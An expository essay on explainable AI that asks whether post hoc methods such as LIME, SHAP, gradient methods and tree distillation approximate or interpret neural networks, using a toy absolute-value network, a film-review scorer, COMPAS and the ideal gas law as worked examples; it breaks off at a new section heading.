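# Whether explanations of AI models are approximations or interpretations

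## The question and the terms it needs

Explainable AI is a branch of computer science that tries to make the behaviour of machine learning models understandable to people. Its hardest cases are artificial neural networks, programs that turn an input (an image, a sentence, a row of medical data) into an output using a great many numbers, called weights, which a training procedure has adjusted to fit examples. Engineers with access to a network can read every weight, but that rarely tells them why a bank's network refused a loan or why a hospital's network flagged a scan. Researchers have therefore built many techniques that produce something shorter and plainer. Philosophers and computer scientists disagree about what these techniques produce. One view is that they produce an approximation, a second and simpler model that behaves roughly like the first. In *What is Interpretability?*, Erasmus,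 Brunet and Fisher (2020) hold instead that the network already has an explanation, though a very difficult one, and that the techniques interpret that explanation.

### A network small enough to work by hand

The dispute fits inside a network with four weights. It takes one number, x, and passes it to two hidden units, which are small calculators sitting between input and output. The first unit multiplies x by 1 and the second multiplies it by −1. Each then applies a function called ReLU (short for rectified linear unit), which leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into zero. The output unit multiplies each of the two results by 1 and adds them. Altogether the network computes

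ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) = |x|,

the absolute value of x. Erasmus and colleagues also use a network that has learned the absolute value as an example, treating it simply as the function h(x) = |x|.

If the input is −3, the first hidden unit computes 1 × −3 = −3, which ReLU turns into 0. The second computes −1 × −3 = 3, which ReLU leaves unchanged. The output is 0 + 3 = 3.

Suppose someone asks why the network returned 3. One possible reply is the calculation just given, which lists the input, the weights, and what each unit does with them. Anyone who follows the steps arrives at 3. Another possible reply is "it drops the minus sign". This reply leaves out the hidden units, but anyone who hears it can immediately predict the output for −7.

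It hardly matters which reply one gives for a network with four weights, but large networks have billions. A person reading one weight a second without stopping would need almost 32 years just to read the first billion. The philosopher Paul Humphreys calls a computation epistemically opaque when it has too many relevant steps for a human to follow in reasonable time, as Beisbart and Räz (2022) report in *Philosophy of science at sea*, a survey of the philosophical literature.

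Beisbart and Räz add that scientists who know all the parameters of a network still cannot easily match the activity of its units to features they recognise in the data. Even the small network shows some of this difficulty, because the effect of a weight depends on the input. Changing the first hidden unit's weight from 1 to 5 has no effect at the input −3, because ReLU(−15) is still zero, but it raises the output from 3 to 15 at the input 3. In a bigger network, the effect also depends on the other weights. *Scientific Inference With Interpretable Machine Learning* (2022) makes the same point about a network with three layers, where a high value of one weight may raise the output, lower it or leave it unchanged, depending on everything else in the model.

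### The pieces of an explanation

Philosophers of science call the thing to be explained the *explanandum* and whatever does the explaining the *explanans*. *From Explanations to Interpretability and Back* (Räz, 2024) uses the stock example of a window that shattered because someone threw a rock at it. The shattering is the explanandum and the rock is the explanans. For the small network, the explanandum could be the output 3, and the explanans could be the weights, the input and the calculation.

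The thing to be explained could also be larger than a single prediction. In *Axe the X in XAI* (2024), Páez argues for settling this first, because explanation methods have two very different targets, a single prediction or the entire function that a trained model computes. The wording of the question also matters. Asking "Why 3 rather than −3?" directs attention to the second hidden unit, whose weight of −1 flips the sign, while "Why 3 rather than 4?" directs it to the input. Räz finds that such contrasts help narrow a request, but warns that they can exclude what most needs explaining, such as why anyone chose this model.

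An explanation is *local* if it covers one output or a small region of inputs, and *global* if it covers the whole model. For a model that computes |x|, "for negative inputs the output is −x" is a local explanation, and "the output is |x|" is a global one.

A *post hoc method* analyzes a model after training without changing it. A very simple example is to feed in −3, then −3.1, then −2.9, and note that the output goes to 3.1 and then to 2.9, without looking at the hidden units. The alternative is to build a model that people can follow from the start. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) urges this approach for decisions such as parole. But many modern models, including large language models, have no known version that is interpretable by design. For these, according to Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026) in *Position*, post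 hoc methods are often the only tools available.

Many post hoc methods produce a *surrogate model*, a simpler model fitted to the outputs of the original. The straight line g(x) = −x is a local surrogate for the small network near −3. A crude global surrogate would be a three-branch rule that outputs 3 if x is below −2, 1 if x is between −2 and 2, and 3 if x is above 2. For inputs from −4 to 4, the rule's output is always within 1 of the network's.

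*Fidelity* is how closely a surrogate's outputs match those of the original model on a stated set of inputs. It depends on which inputs are in the set. The line −x has perfect fidelity on negative numbers but is wrong on every positive one, so it agrees with the network on half of the inputs −3, −2, −1, 1, 2 and 3. Fidelity also measures only outputs. The instruction "take the larger of x and −x" matches the network everywhere, although no part of the network compares two numbers.

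*Factivity* is the requirement that whatever explains must be true. Páez (2020), in *The Pragmatic Turn in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, applies it to both the explanans and the explanandum, and gives the usual reason for it: philosophers who drop the requirement seem forced to admit that discarded theories, such as the phlogiston theory, really did explain things. As a general claim about the small network, "the output is −x" is false, since the input 5 gives 5. Adding "whenever x is negative" makes it true. The three-branch rule is harder to repair because, between −4 and 4, it gives the exact output at only four inputs (−3, −1, 1 and 3). At all other inputs in that range, it is a close but false statement of what the network computes.

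### Explaining the model and explaining the world

Suppose x now stands for how many degrees a room is above or below its thermostat setting, and the output is a forecast of how many units of power the building will use to correct the difference. When the room is three degrees too cold, the network forecasts 3 units.

"Why 3?" can now mean why the network returned 3, which the weights and the input explain, or why the building will draw three units, which depends on heaters, insulation and the weather. If the building in fact draws five, there is nothing to explain on the second reading, because the building did not draw three units. The network still returned 3, and its weights and input still explain why.

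The distinction is easy to lose in real applications. The main example in Erasmus and colleagues is a neural network used in a hospital to sort mammograms by breast density, a risk factor for cancer. A method for marking the pixels that most influenced the label "dense" addresses why the network applied that label. It doesn't address why the woman's tissue is dense or why dense tissue is associated with cancer, which are biological questions. Rudin notes that when people in machine learning talk of explaining a black box, they mean understanding how the model works, not how the world works.

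*In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (Oh, 2024) calls the two aims model understanding and phenomenon understanding, and distinguishes them using three functions. The phenomenon is f, the model's learned approximation to it is h\*, and the post hoc method's interpretable approximation to h\* is p\*. In the thermostat case, f is the building's real demand for power, h\* is |x|, and p\* might be the line −x. Critics of post hoc methods mostly look at the gap between h\* and p\*, whereas a scientist who wants to learn about buildings cares about the gap between f and p\*. An explanation can be close to h\* but far from f. The line −x, for example, matches the network exactly in every cold room, so it repeats every mistake the network makes about cold rooms.

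The parts of a network need not correspond to parts of the world, even when they seem to. In the small network, the first hidden unit is active only when the room is too warm and the second only when it is too cold, so they look like a cooling part and a heating part. But a different network can make the same forecasts for every x from −10 upwards. Let its hidden units compute ReLU(x) and ReLU(x + 10), and let its output be twice the first, minus the second, plus 10. The result is again |x|. At −3, for instance, the hidden values are 0 and 7, and the output is 0 − 7 + 10 = 3. The second unit is now active in both warm and cold rooms, and it matches nothing in the heating system. If training checks only the forecasts, it gives no reason to prefer one network to the other. *Scientific Inference With Interpretable Machine Learning* concludes more generally that neural networks contain elements,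 such as weights and activation functions like ReLU, with no counterpart in the phenomenon.

Authors disagree about whether an opaque network can teach people something about the world. Beisbart, in *Digging deeper with deep learning?*, describes a common claim that deep networks, meaning networks with many layers, cannot give people any understanding of real phenomena, and a more recent group of authors who think they can. Sullivan (2022) belongs to the second group and argues in *Understanding from Machine Learning Models* that the understanding people get from a model is limited by "link uncertainty", a lack of evidence connecting the model to the thing it models, rather than by the model's complexity. If that is right, someone who wants to understand the building would do better to collect meter readings than to study the weights.

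### Disputed words and three positions

"Explainable" and "interpretable" have no agreed meanings in the field. Zhong (2026) observes in *GFGE* that some authors distinguish them and others use them interchangeably, and *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) complains that this looseness helps the field's defenders sidestep criticism. People who build these systems also disagree. Of the 15 interviewed for *Adoption of Explainable Natural Language Processing* (2025), seven thought the two words were interchangeable, and ten tied "interpretability" to understanding a model's inner workings. Rudin reserves "interpretable" for models with a form simple or constrained enough to follow, while Beisbart and Räz choose not to distinguish the two words.

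"Explanation" is no better defined. Moshkovitz and colleagues used a language model to review 617 papers on explainability from three leading machine learning conferences in 2023 and 2024. Of these papers, 77% introduced new methods, but only 11% formally defined any goal for explanation. These figures are rough, since the language model agreed with human readers on 88% of a sample of just 25 answers, but the gap between 77% and 11% is too wide for that to matter much.

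This has led to three positions on what the methods do. According to the *approximation view*, explaining a model means supplying a simpler model that closely matches its behaviour, as the line −x does for the small network near −3. Rudin reports that this is the most common use of "explanation" in machine learning, though she objects to it. Mittelstadt, Russell and Wachter (2018), in *Explaining Explanations in AI*, also found that the field concentrated on simplified models that approximate the true criteria behind decisions.

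In the *interpretation view* of Erasmus and colleagues, the weights and the calculation already explain the output 3. A method that yields "it drops the minus sign" relates this explanation, the *interpretandum*, to a more understandable one, the *interpretans*. They treat approximation as one of several ways to get from the first to the second.

Páez proposes dropping the word "explanation" for opaque models and speaking of "understandable AI" instead. The aim is then understanding, which people show by using a system successfully and drawing correct inferences from it. For example, they might work out, without running the small network, that an input of −7 will give 7.

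## Explanation as approximation of a model

The small network needs no second model to explain it, because "the output is |x|" is short and exactly right. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, observe that a simple model is its own best explanation. A complex model needs a simpler "explanation model", which they define as "any interpretable approximation of the original model". One attraction of this definition is that it makes explanations testable, since anyone can feed the same inputs to both models and compare the outputs.

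An obvious worry is that an approximation is second best, and that a cleverer researcher would find an explanation that is both short and exact. Suzuki and Wang (2026), in *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI*, proved that a good model of a sufficiently complex task has no such explanation. They measure complexity by C(y | x), the length of the shortest program that turns an input x into the right output y. Q(y | x) is the probability that the model gives to that output, so −log Q(y | x) is small when the model performs well. An explanation e counts as completely faithful if a fixed program could use it to recompute the model's probabilities to any precision. Apart from a constant and a small logarithmic term, its length |e| then satisfies

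−log Q(y | x) + |e| ≥ C(y | x).

The argument comes from data compression. Someone who has e can recompute the model's probabilities and then needs only a short code to identify y, because likely outputs can have short codes. The explanation and the code together amount to a program for y, so their combined length is at least that of the shortest program for y. If the task is complex and the model is good, the explanation therefore has to be long.

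Suzuki and Wang conclude that researchers should explain the parts of a model's behaviour that matter for an application and give up on complete faithfulness. But their argument rests on the hypothesis that writing text is complex as measured by C(y | x). Nobody can compute C(y | x) for a real task, so they can only infer this from the fact that programs wrote text badly until large language models arrived.

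### The formula and the choices in it

Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022), in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, express the approximation view in one formula:

g\* = argmin over g in G of E[ℓ(f, g, x₀, ξ)], with ξ drawn from Z.

Here f is the model and x₀ is the input whose output someone wants explained. A random disturbance ξ, drawn from a distribution Z, turns x₀ into another input. The loss ℓ measures how far apart f and g are at that input, and E averages the loss over many disturbances. The explanation g\* is the model in the class G with the smallest average loss.

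Whoever uses the formula has to choose the class G, the loss ℓ and the neighbourhood Z. The small network shows how much depends on each. Take straight lines g(x) = ax + b as the class, squared error as the loss, and all inputs from −1 to 1, equally weighted, as the neighbourhood. The total squared error is

∫ (|x| − ax − b)² dx = 2/3 + (2/3)a² + 2b² − 2b,

which is smallest when a = 0 and b = 1/2. The best line is therefore the constant 1/2, with an error of 1/6. As an explanation it is terrible, because it suggests that x does not matter, when the output depends on nothing else.

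If the neighbourhood shrinks to the inputs from 0.25 to 0.75, the best line is g(x) = x, which has no error there. But at x = −1 this line gives −1, while the network gives 1.

Changing the loss can also change the explanation. On the interval from −1 to 3, the least-squares line has a slope of 11/16, or about 0.69. A loss that compares slopes instead of outputs gives a slope of 1/2, because the network's slope is −1 on a quarter of the interval and 1 on the rest. A richer class of explanations, such as lines with one bend, allows a perfect fit on every interval, but the explanation is a little harder to read.

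### LIME

The best-known local method is LIME, short for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) introduced in *Why Should I Trust You?*. It minimises

L(f, g, πₓ) + Ω(g),

where L is the disagreement between f and g, πₓ gives more weight to inputs close to x, and Ω is a penalty for complexity. For a linear model, Ω can simply forbid more than K non-zero weights.

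Suppose a program scores film reviews, with positive numbers for praise, and someone wants to know why it gave the review "not bad" a score of 2. LIME first represents the review as a human-readable list of words, each either present or absent. It then deletes words at random and runs the program on what is left. Say the program gives 0 to the empty text, −1 to "not" alone and −3 to "bad" alone. LIME weights these results by how close each text is to the original, using exp(−D²/σ²), where D is the distance and σ sets how quickly the weight falls. Finally, it picks the K most useful words and fits a linear model to the scores by least squares.

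If all four texts get equal weight, which keeps the arithmetic simple, the best fit is

g = −1.5 + 2 × (not) + 0 × (bad),

where each word counts as 1 if present and 0 if absent. According to this explanation, "not" raises the score by 2 and "bad" makes no difference. Both are correct as averages, since "bad" lowers the score by 3 on its own and raises it by 3 after "not". However, the linear model misses each of the four scores by 1.5, and gives the review itself 0.5 rather than 2.

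Approximations this crude can still expose a faulty model. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to tell posts about Christianity from posts about atheism, and it was right on 94% of held-out posts. LIME showed that in one case it had relied on words such as "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with religion. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, 99% of them in the atheism class. The approximation was enough to show that the classifier would fail on other texts.

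Ribeiro and colleagues also describe two ways LIME can fail. If a model labels sepia-toned photographs "retro", no list of present and absent image patches can explain the label. If a model is highly non-linear even close to x, no linear model may fit it there. *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees* (2026) addresses the second problem by changing the class G from linear models to tree-based ones.

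### SHAP

SHAP, from Lundberg and Lee, also explains a prediction by adding up a contribution from each feature, but it takes the contributions from game theory. The Shapley value is a way of dividing a team's winnings among its members. The contribution of feature i is

φᵢ = Σ [|S|! (M − |S| − 1)! / M!] × [f(S with i) − f(S)],

where M is the number of features and the sum runs over every set S of features that leaves out i. In effect, the formula adds the features in every possible order and averages the change that i makes.

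In the review, adding "not" first changes the score from 0 to −1, and adding it after "bad" changes the score from −3 to 2. These changes of −1 and 5 average 2, which is the contribution of "not". For "bad", the changes are −3 and 3, so its contribution is 0. The two contributions add up to 2, the review's score.

Removing an applicant's income from the input to a model that predicts loan repayment is harder than deleting a word from a text, because the model needs some value for income. SHAP handles a missing feature by averaging the model's output over values that the feature might have. Most software draws these values without regard to the applicant's other features, so the average may include combinations that rarely occur, such as a high salary with no job.

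Lundberg and Lee show that Shapley values are the only additive contributions with three properties. The contributions must add up to the model's output (local accuracy), a missing feature must contribute nothing (missingness), and if a model changes so that a feature matters at least as much in every combination of the other features, that feature's contribution must not fall (consistency). LIME's fit violated local accuracy when it gave the review 0.5.

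They also show that LIME's regression yields Shapley values if the weights change. A text that keeps k of the M features gets the weight

(M − 1) / [(M choose k) × k × (M − k)].

This weight is infinite when k is 0 or M, which forces the linear model to be exact for the empty text and the full review. The result here is g = 0 + 2 × (not) + 0 × (bad). The slopes are the same as before, but the errors are now 0 on the empty text and the full review and 3 on each single word. The total squared error over the four texts is 18, compared with 9 for the equal-weight fit. Matching the full review's output exactly therefore made the overall approximation worse, and the argument for SHAP depends on caring most about that output.

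### Distilling a network into a decision tree

Distillation means training a surrogate for the whole model, often a decision tree, which sorts inputs by a series of questions. In *Distilling a Neural Network Into a Soft Decision Tree*, Frosst and Hinton (2017) argue that networks are hard to explain because they spread what they have learned over many units in many layers, whereas a tree makes a sequence of decisions that a person can follow. Their "soft" tree, in which each question yields a probability instead of a definite yes or no, generalised better when trained using a network's predictions than when trained on the data alone.

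*Interpretability via Model Extraction* (2017) gives a method that only needs to query the network. The method estimates how the inputs are distributed so that it can generate new ones, then grows a decision tree from the top. At each branching point, it generates inputs that reach that point, labels them with the network, and chooses the single-feature test that best separates the labels. The paper measures fidelity as the share of held-out inputs on which the tree and the network agree.

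Generating new inputs matters because few real examples reach a tree's deeper branches. If every question splits the data in half, only about 31 of 1,000 examples reach a branch five questions down. In tests reported in *Interpreting Blackbox Models via Model Extraction* (2017), the resulting trees had higher fidelity at every size than ordinary decision trees and "born-again" trees, an earlier kind whose method had difficulty generating new inputs for deeper branches.

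Increasing a tree's fidelity usually requires making it larger. The three-branch rule in the previous section is a small tree, and it stays within 1 of the network for inputs from −4 to 4. A tree with a constant output on each branch would need 39 branches to stay within 0.1. People could still read the larger tree, but they might well not notice that it describes the absolute value.

Looking inside the network can make the tree easier to find. *Towards a theory of model distillation* (2024) presents an algorithm that finds one in polynomial time, meaning that the running time does not grow exponentially with the size of the problem. The algorithm assumes that the network's internal activity encodes the tree's paths linearly. Methods that only query the network have no comparably fast algorithm.

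A close match on a test set is weaker than functional equivalence, which *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) defines as agreement between the surrogate and the original on every input in the domain of interest. How hard it is to guarantee equivalence depends on the kinds of model involved.

### Eight methods and a no-free-lunch theorem

Han and colleagues showed that eight popular explanation methods all fit a linear model to f, and differ only in the neighbourhood and the loss. These include methods that do not look like approximations, such as those that just report a gradient, which is how steeply the output rises or falls as each feature changes.

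| Method | How it changes the input x₀ | What it compares |
|---|---|---|
| C-LIME | Adds random noise | Outputs |
| SmoothGrad | Adds random noise | Gradients |
| Vanilla Gradients | Adds noise that shrinks towards zero | Gradients |
| Integrated Gradients | Multiplies it by a random number from 0 to 1 | Gradients |
| Gradients × Input | Multiplies it by a number approaching 1 | Gradients |
| LIME | Switches features off, favouring nearby inputs | Outputs |
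| KernelSHAP | Switches features off, with Shapley weights | Outputs |
| Occlusion | Removes one feature at a time | Changes in output |

SmoothGrad adds noise to the input many times and averages the gradients of f to produce its explanation. This explanation is also the weight vector w of the linear model whose weights are closest, in squared error, to those gradients, because the average of a set of vectors minimises the total squared distance to them.

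This helps explain why methods disagree about the same prediction even when each is calculated correctly. For the small network at x = 0.5, Vanilla Gradients gives 1, the slope at that point. SmoothGrad, with noise of standard deviation 1, gives about 0.38, because around 31% of the noisy inputs are negative and have a slope of −1. Gradients × Input gives 0.5, the slope multiplied by the input.

The unification is incomplete. Han and colleagues require f and g to accept the same inputs, but LIME as originally described does not meet this requirement when f takes continuous numbers and g takes only "present" or "absent". Several well-known methods do not fit the framework, including Grad-CAM, which highlights regions of an image, and DeepLIFT, which passes contributions backwards through a network. DeepLIFT can assign different contributions in two networks that compute the same function,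 so its explanations cannot be approximations of f alone. Lundberg and Lee do count DeepLIFT among their explanation models, but on the weaker ground that its contributions add up to the output.

Han and colleagues derive a "no free lunch" theorem from the shared formula. Let d(f, G) be the smallest maximum loss over all inputs that any model g in G can achieve. Then any explanation g\*, however well it fits one neighbourhood of x₀, has a maximum loss of at least d(f, G) in another neighbourhood of x₀.

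To prove this, we take the input where g\* has its highest loss and use the straight line from x₀ to that input as the new neighbourhood. The maximum loss of g\* on this line is then its maximum loss over all inputs. This is at least d(f, G), because d(f, G) is the smallest maximum loss of any model in G.

For the small network on [−1, 1], with straight lines and squared error, d(f, G) is 1/4. The line with the smallest maximum error is again the constant 1/2, which is off by 1/2 at −1, 0 and 1. The line g(x) = x matches the network exactly near x₀ = 0.5, but at −1, its worst input, it is off by 2, a squared error of 4. So the bad neighbourhood extends from 0.5 to −1.

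The theorem proves less than its name suggests. It doesn't show that any method fails close to x₀, because a "neighbourhood" can be as large as the proof needs and a method counts as failing there if it does badly at a single point. The theorem also doesn't apply when f itself belongs to G, since d(f, G) is then zero. It does imply that nobody can rank explanations without first specifying which inputs matter. Han and colleagues found the same in an experiment on a network that predicts life expectancy. They changed the features that each method rated as unimportant and measured how much the output moved. When they set those features to zero, LIME, KernelSHAP, Occlusion and the two methods that multiply by the input did best. When they added random noise instead, SmoothGrad and Vanilla Gradients did best.

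### How closely explanations match their models

If an explanation approximates a model, it should be possible to reconstruct the model's outputs from the explanation. Selbæk and Hammer (2026) tried this in *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce*. They read each feature's effect off an explanation, added up the effects, and compared the totals with the model's outputs on new data. They fitted only the overall level, so a good score had to come from the explanation.

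Across 13 real datasets and four kinds of model, SHAP reproduced 80% of the variance in the models' outputs and LIME 54%. Partial dependence plots, which show a model's average output as one feature varies, reproduced 70%. When Selbæk and Hammer shuffled the values within each explanation, the scores fell below zero, which is worse than always guessing the model's average output. LIME scored low partly because its effects were too small in scale. When they rescaled the effects, its score rose to 76%.

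They also proved that if the features are statistically independent, adding up the partial dependence curves gives the best approximation by single-feature effects, and any remaining error comes from interactions between features. In the film-review example, suppose "not" and "bad" each appear in half of all texts, independently of each other. The best additive explanation then reproduces only 4/13 of the variance, about 31%, because the program's output depends mostly on whether the two words occur together.

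The loss was smaller on real data. Selbæk and Hammer measured how well each predictor separated positive from negative cases in the real outcomes, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The original models scored 0.917, the predictors built from SHAP scored 0.895, and a simple additive model trained directly on the data scored 0.900. This raises a question for the approximation view, because someone who looks only at single-feature effects may learn as much from a model that needs no explaining. That possibility fits Rudin's advice for high-stakes decisions.

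The trade-off between fidelity and size remains when language models build the surrogates. In *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model through queries* (2026), a language model and a human analyst each built surrogates for models that predict outcomes such as death. The language model's surrogates were closer to the originals, with an average error in log-odds of 0.126, compared with 0.186 for the analyst's. But they were also larger, with a median of 128 terms compared with 42. A fidelity score does not measure whether a doctor would be better off with the more accurate surrogate.

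Two models can also produce the same outputs for different reasons. Suppose a room has two thermometers that always agree, and one forecasting model reads the first while another reads the second. The models make identical forecasts until a thermometer breaks, but an explanation of which thermometer one model uses is false of the other. *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026) tests for a similar problem when researchers study an open language model in place of a closed one whose internals they cannot see. A surrogate that made similar predictions did not necessarily give similar importance to the same parts of the input. The paper recommends checking a surrogate at the level researchers want to draw conclusions about.

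For surrogates in general, *Context-Adaptive Inference* (2026) advises publishing the explanation with its neighbourhood, the share of test cases where the local fit is acceptable, and any places where local and global surrogates disagree.

### When an explanation carries no information

An explanation can have perfect fidelity and still be useless. For example, "The output is 3 because the output is 3" is faithful to the small network. To rule out such cases, Günther, Szabados and colleagues ask in *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions* (2025) what someone learns from an explanation beyond the prediction itself.

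Their definition starts from what the person already knows, namely that f belongs to some class of functions F. Once the person sees the output f(x₀), only the functions in F with that same output at x₀ remain possible. Call this set F_predict. After the explanation arrives, the possibilities shrink to F_explain, the functions that also have the same explanation at x₀. The explanation is *informative* if

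Rₙ(F_explain) < Rₙ(F_predict),

where Rₙ is Rademacher complexity, a measure of how flexible a set of functions is. To calculate it, pick n random inputs, label each one +1 or −1 by tossing a coin, and see how well the best function in the set fits those labels, on average over many repetitions. A very flexible set can fit almost any labels. Ruling out a few functions is therefore not enough to make an explanation informative. The functions that remain must be less able to fit noise.

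Suppose we know that f(0.5) = 0.5 and that the slope there is 1. If f has to be a straight line, then f(x) = x. But if f can be any differentiable function, it remains almost unconstrained, because it could have a slope of 1 at exactly 0.5 and then turn sharply. The proof for gradients uses this freedom. We can take the function in F_predict that best fits the random labels and bend it in a tiny region around x₀ until it has the required slope. The region can be small enough to miss all n inputs, so the function fits the labels as well as before, and the complexity does not fall.

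A limit on how fast the slope can change makes the gradient useful again. If the slope changes by at most 1 per unit of x, then f(0.7) must lie within 0.02 of 0.7. Günther and colleagues found the same pattern for three other kinds of explanation. An anchor is a rule, such as "income below 20,000", for which most or all inputs that satisfy it get the same label as x₀. A counterfactual is a changed version of x₀ that gets a different label.

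| Explanation | Uninformative if f could be | Informative if |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Any differentiable function, or any polynomial | The slope has a limit, and so does its rate of change |
| SHAP | A decision tree of any depth | The tree's depth has a limit |
| Anchor with exceptions | A decision tree of any depth | The tree's depth has a limit, or the rule has no exceptions |
| Counterfactual | Any continuous function, or a decision tree of any depth | The tree's depth has a limit, or no closer input has a different label |

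The result for SHAP is the most surprising, since SHAP averages over large parts of the input space, not just a small region around x₀. SHAP recovers each feature's contribution exactly for sums of single-feature functions, but it fails even for these if the functions can be trees of any depth. Such trees can fit all n random labels using tiny regions that have no effect on the SHAP values at x₀.

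One could object that a local explanation only has to account for f(x₀), not the rest of f. Günther and colleagues reply that the methods examine f at other inputs to produce the explanation, so the explanation should constrain what f does there too. They also say they cannot see how to judge explanation methods formally if every explanation stands alone.

Another limitation is that the theorems cover every model f could be. The class of all decision trees includes bizarre ones that training on real data would never produce, so the theorems are compatible with Selbæk and Hammer's finding that SHAP values, pooled over many inputs, predicted the outputs of real tree-based models fairly well. The definition also classes an explanation only as informative or not. A gradient counts as informative under any fixed limit on how fast slopes change, even one so loose that the gradient is useless in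 practice. Günther and colleagues leave it to future work to measure how much information an explanation carries.

The theorems matter most to people who cannot examine the model. A developer who doubts an explanation can run the model on thousands of nearby inputs. An applicant refused a loan may have only the refusal and one explanation, and the bank may be free to make its model as complicated as it likes. Article 86 of the European Union's AI Act gives people a right to an explanation of some decisions, and Günther and colleagues find it hard to imagine that current local methods are adequate for this.

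They suggest that developers supply more information, such as a guarantee that the model is simple or that the explanation changes little within a stated distance of the applicant's data. *Auditing local explanations is hard* similarly defines a local explanation as a simple classifier together with the region where it is supposed to match the model. A bank that told an applicant "Your income counted against you" would then also give the range of incomes for which it claims this is true, and an auditor could check whether the model behaves that way within the range.

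## Whether a false approximation can explain

A bank that gives the range within which its explanation holds is admitting that the explanation may fail outside it. Rudin argues that any explanation of a black box, meaning a model too complicated or too secret for people to follow, must fail for some inputs, and that this is a reason not to rely on it. The argument has five steps:

1. An explanation of a black box is a second model, simple enough for people to follow.
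2. If the second model were completely faithful to what the black box computes, the two models would be the same.
3. Nobody would then need the black box, and it would never have been a real black box, since people could follow it.
4. So an explanation of a real black box is unfaithful for some inputs.
5. If people cannot tell which inputs those are, they cannot trust the explanation, and so they cannot trust the black box either.

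The second step wrongly equates matching a model's outputs with carrying out the same computation. Someone who had the instruction "take the larger of x and −x" could use it in place of the small network and still not know how the network had worked. The fourth step is more secure than the argument for it, though, because Suzuki and Wang's proof leads to much the same conclusion for complex tasks.

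A false approximation may still explain a particular output well. The line −x gives the wrong output for every positive input to the small network, but this hardly matters to someone asking why the input −3 gave 3.

A correct output doesn't make an explanation good either. At −3, the three-branch rule gives 3, as the network does. But the rule implies that −2.9 would also give 3, when the network gives 2.9, so the rule is wrong about what the output depends on.

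This complicates an example that Rudin uses for the fifth step. Rudin reasons that if an explanation model agrees with the black box 90% of the time, a tenth of the explanations are wrong, so nobody can trust any of them. But anyone who can run both models can check whether they agree on the case at hand, and discard the explanation if they don't. The 90% doesn't measure how many of the remaining explanations are like the three-branch rule at −3. Rudin may be right to distrust them, but the agreement rate doesn't measure how much distrust is warranted. The fifth step still holds for a loan applicant who can run neither model.

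### The right outputs for the wrong reasons

Rudin thinks the more important mistake is to assume that a model with the right outputs also shows the right reasons for them. The main example is COMPAS, a proprietary tool that American courts use in parole and bail decisions to predict whether someone will be arrested again. The news organisation ProPublica built a linear model of COMPAS that depended on race, and accused COMPAS of depending on race even after allowing for age and criminal history. Rudin replies that COMPAS seems to be non-linear and may depend on race only through race's correlation with age and criminal history.

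Suppose, for example, that a program predicts an arrest for anyone with more than three earlier offences and uses no other information. In one town, 80 of the 100 people in the north have more than three earlier offences, as do 20 of the 100 people in the south. The rule "predict an arrest if the person lives in the north" matches the program's predictions for 80 people in the north and 80 in the south, which is 80% of the town. But the program never receives an address, so the explanation "it predicts your arrest because you live in the north" is false for everyone.

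Rudin suggests calling such models "summaries of predictions" or "trends" rather than explanations. Those terms suit the north rule well, since the program does predict arrests for four times as many northerners as southerners.

Rudin thinks people could do without COMPAS. It uses more than 130 factors, but a list of three rules about age, sex and earlier offences has similar error rates on data from Broward County, Florida. The list could replace COMPAS but doesn't explain it, because two equally accurate models can make mistakes about different people.

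Philosophers call a general version of this worry the rationalisation objection. The objection is that a surrogate works differently from the original model and does not always match it, so it offers plausible reasons made up afterwards. Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring (2025), in *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI*, accept that post hoc explanations do not replicate a model's reasoning, but argue that they can still improve doctors' functional understanding (roughly, a grasp of what a system does but not how) and can make doctors who work with AI more accurate.

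This seems right for some uses. A doctor who learns that a tool overrates the risk in scans from one machine can adjust for the error without knowing its cause. But the north rule would mislead someone even about what the program does, because it implies that moving south would change the prediction. A surrogate doesn't need to reproduce the original's inner steps, but it must correctly predict which changes to the input would change the output.

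### The comparison with the ideal gas law

*SIDEs* (Sullivan 2024) takes up a reply that the philosopher Will Fleisher made to the critics in 2022. Fleisher grants that surrogates compute a different function from the original model and match it imperfectly. But he denies that people therefore learn little from them, because scientists learn a great deal from models with both faults.

The standard example is the ideal gas law,

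PV = nRT,

where P is the pressure of a gas, V its volume, n the amount of gas in moles, T its temperature and R a constant. The model behind the law treats molecules as if they took up no space and did not attract one another. No such molecules exist. These are idealisations, falsehoods that scientists put into a model on purpose.

For one mole of carbon dioxide at 300 kelvin in a 25-litre container, the law gives a pressure of 0.998 bar. The van der Waals equation, which allows for the size of molecules and the attraction between them, gives 0.994 bar, so the law's false assumptions cause an error of less than half a percent. If we squeeze the same gas into half a litre, the law gives 49.9 bar and the van der Waals equation gives 40.0, so the law's figure is about 25% too high.

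Fleisher argues that idealisations help people understand a complex system partly because they are false. They make a model simple enough to use. They can also show what doesn't matter. Setting the attraction between molecules to zero, for example, is so obviously false that a physicist takes it to mean that attraction makes no difference in the case being modelled. Other idealisations remove things that do matter so that one pattern stands out. Biologists have used a game between two bats in an infinite population that reproduces asexually to explain why vampire bats feed blood to hungry companions. These assumptions are false of real bats, but they isolate the long-term benefit of returning favours.

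Fleisher finds the same benefits in LIME. LIME replaces a network with a linear equation, greys out the parts of an image it rates as unimportant, and leaves out large changes to a loan application in favour of small ones the applicant might actually make.

The film-review example from the previous section is a problem for this comparison. LIME gave the word "bad" a weight of zero in "not bad". If that zero works like the zero in the gas law, it means that "bad" makes no difference, but deleting "bad" changes the program's score from 2 to −1. Physicists are entitled to leave molecular attraction out of the 25-litre calculation because they can put it back and see that the pressure barely changes. Fleisher's argument therefore shows that a false model can explain, which is enough to defeat the rationalisation objection in principle, but it doesn't show that a given surrogate's falsehoods are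 harmless. Fleisher concedes that the current methods may be poorly supported in many uses, since they often disagree about the same prediction.

### Telling an idealisation from a deception

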